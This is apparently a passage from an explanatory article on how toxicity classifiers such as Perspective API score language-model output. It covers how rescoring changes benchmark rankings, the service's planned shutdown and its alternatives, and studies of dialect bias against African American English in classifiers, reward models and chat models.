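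This affects comparisons such as Yang and colleagues', which set UDDIA's 2022 scores beside figures from the 2021 DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published texts, UDDIA's average maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Most of the other methods kept their order, but UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than before, because the original table had used a more lenient version of the classifier for UDDIA.

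Toxicity rankings also changed within months. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had been running for about half a year when the researchers rescored its 37 models. The share of texts scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

The prompts need rescoring as well as the new continuations. If researchers still use the 2020 scores to divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic, the toxic group includes many that the newer classifier rates as harmless, and the model looks safer than it would under a consistent standard. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend publishing generated texts with the date of scoring, and rescoring everything whenever someone compares methods.

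### The end of the Perspective API

Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible after the service closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service and names no successor, although it mentions that other tools have drawn on Perspective.

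Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored a new model's output.

Hartmann and colleagues consider none of the alternatives a full replacement for Perspective. Detoxify is open, so researchers can keep using the same version, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, which would recreate the problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a prompt, so researchers who use different prompts measure different things. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible,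 or calibrated open classifiers alongside them.

A good successor would also have to fix Perspective's long-standing faults. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult late in a long chatbot answer didn't affect the score. It rated an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Because it had no information about who was speaking to whom, it could not distinguish a slur used as an insult from its reclaimed use within a group.

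GeDi and PPLM learned toxicity from comments that Jigsaw had released, and researchers then used Jigsaw's classifier to score their output. If the training data and the classifier share the same mistakes about a dialect, avoiding that dialect improves a method's score.

### Evidence from current classifiers and models

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that these biases persist in classifiers and language models. The following studies don't show how much detoxification contributes to them, because none compares a current model with and without it.

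The evidence that classifiers misjudge language used by or about minority groups is fairly consistent. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, from the developers of Detoxify, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They blocked too many reclaimed slurs and too much speech that argues against hatred, but missed hate in coded language.

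The results are more mixed for reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. RAD and similar methods use such models to choose tokens. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers, first in mainstream English and then in a machine translation into African American English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When someone asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher in the translated version.

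All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream English than to the translations. This pattern mostly disappeared on human-written texts, where six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. The rule-based translations may have sounded unnatural, which would lower their scores for reasons mostly unrelated to dialect.

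*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Given the beginning of a tweet in African American English, all six assigned lower perplexity to a continuation in standard English than to the tweet's own ending. This comparison probably exaggerates the preference, because Google's Gemini wrote the standard versions and language models tend to assign low perplexity to machine-written text. When the models had to choose between the two continuations, the results varied. Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time. Gemma 3 chose African American English 63% of the time in the main test but only 43% of the time on a smaller set of tweets.

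The same researchers reduced the preference with a form of constrained decoding. They averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for the two versions of each tweet, then added a multiple of this average in four layers as the model ran. After prompts in African American English, the correction raised the share of cases in which the models picked the matching continuation from 30%–44% to 50%–66%. Their choices after standard English prompts hardly changed. Three native speakers from the research team, who didn't know which text was which, judged the corrected text a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%.
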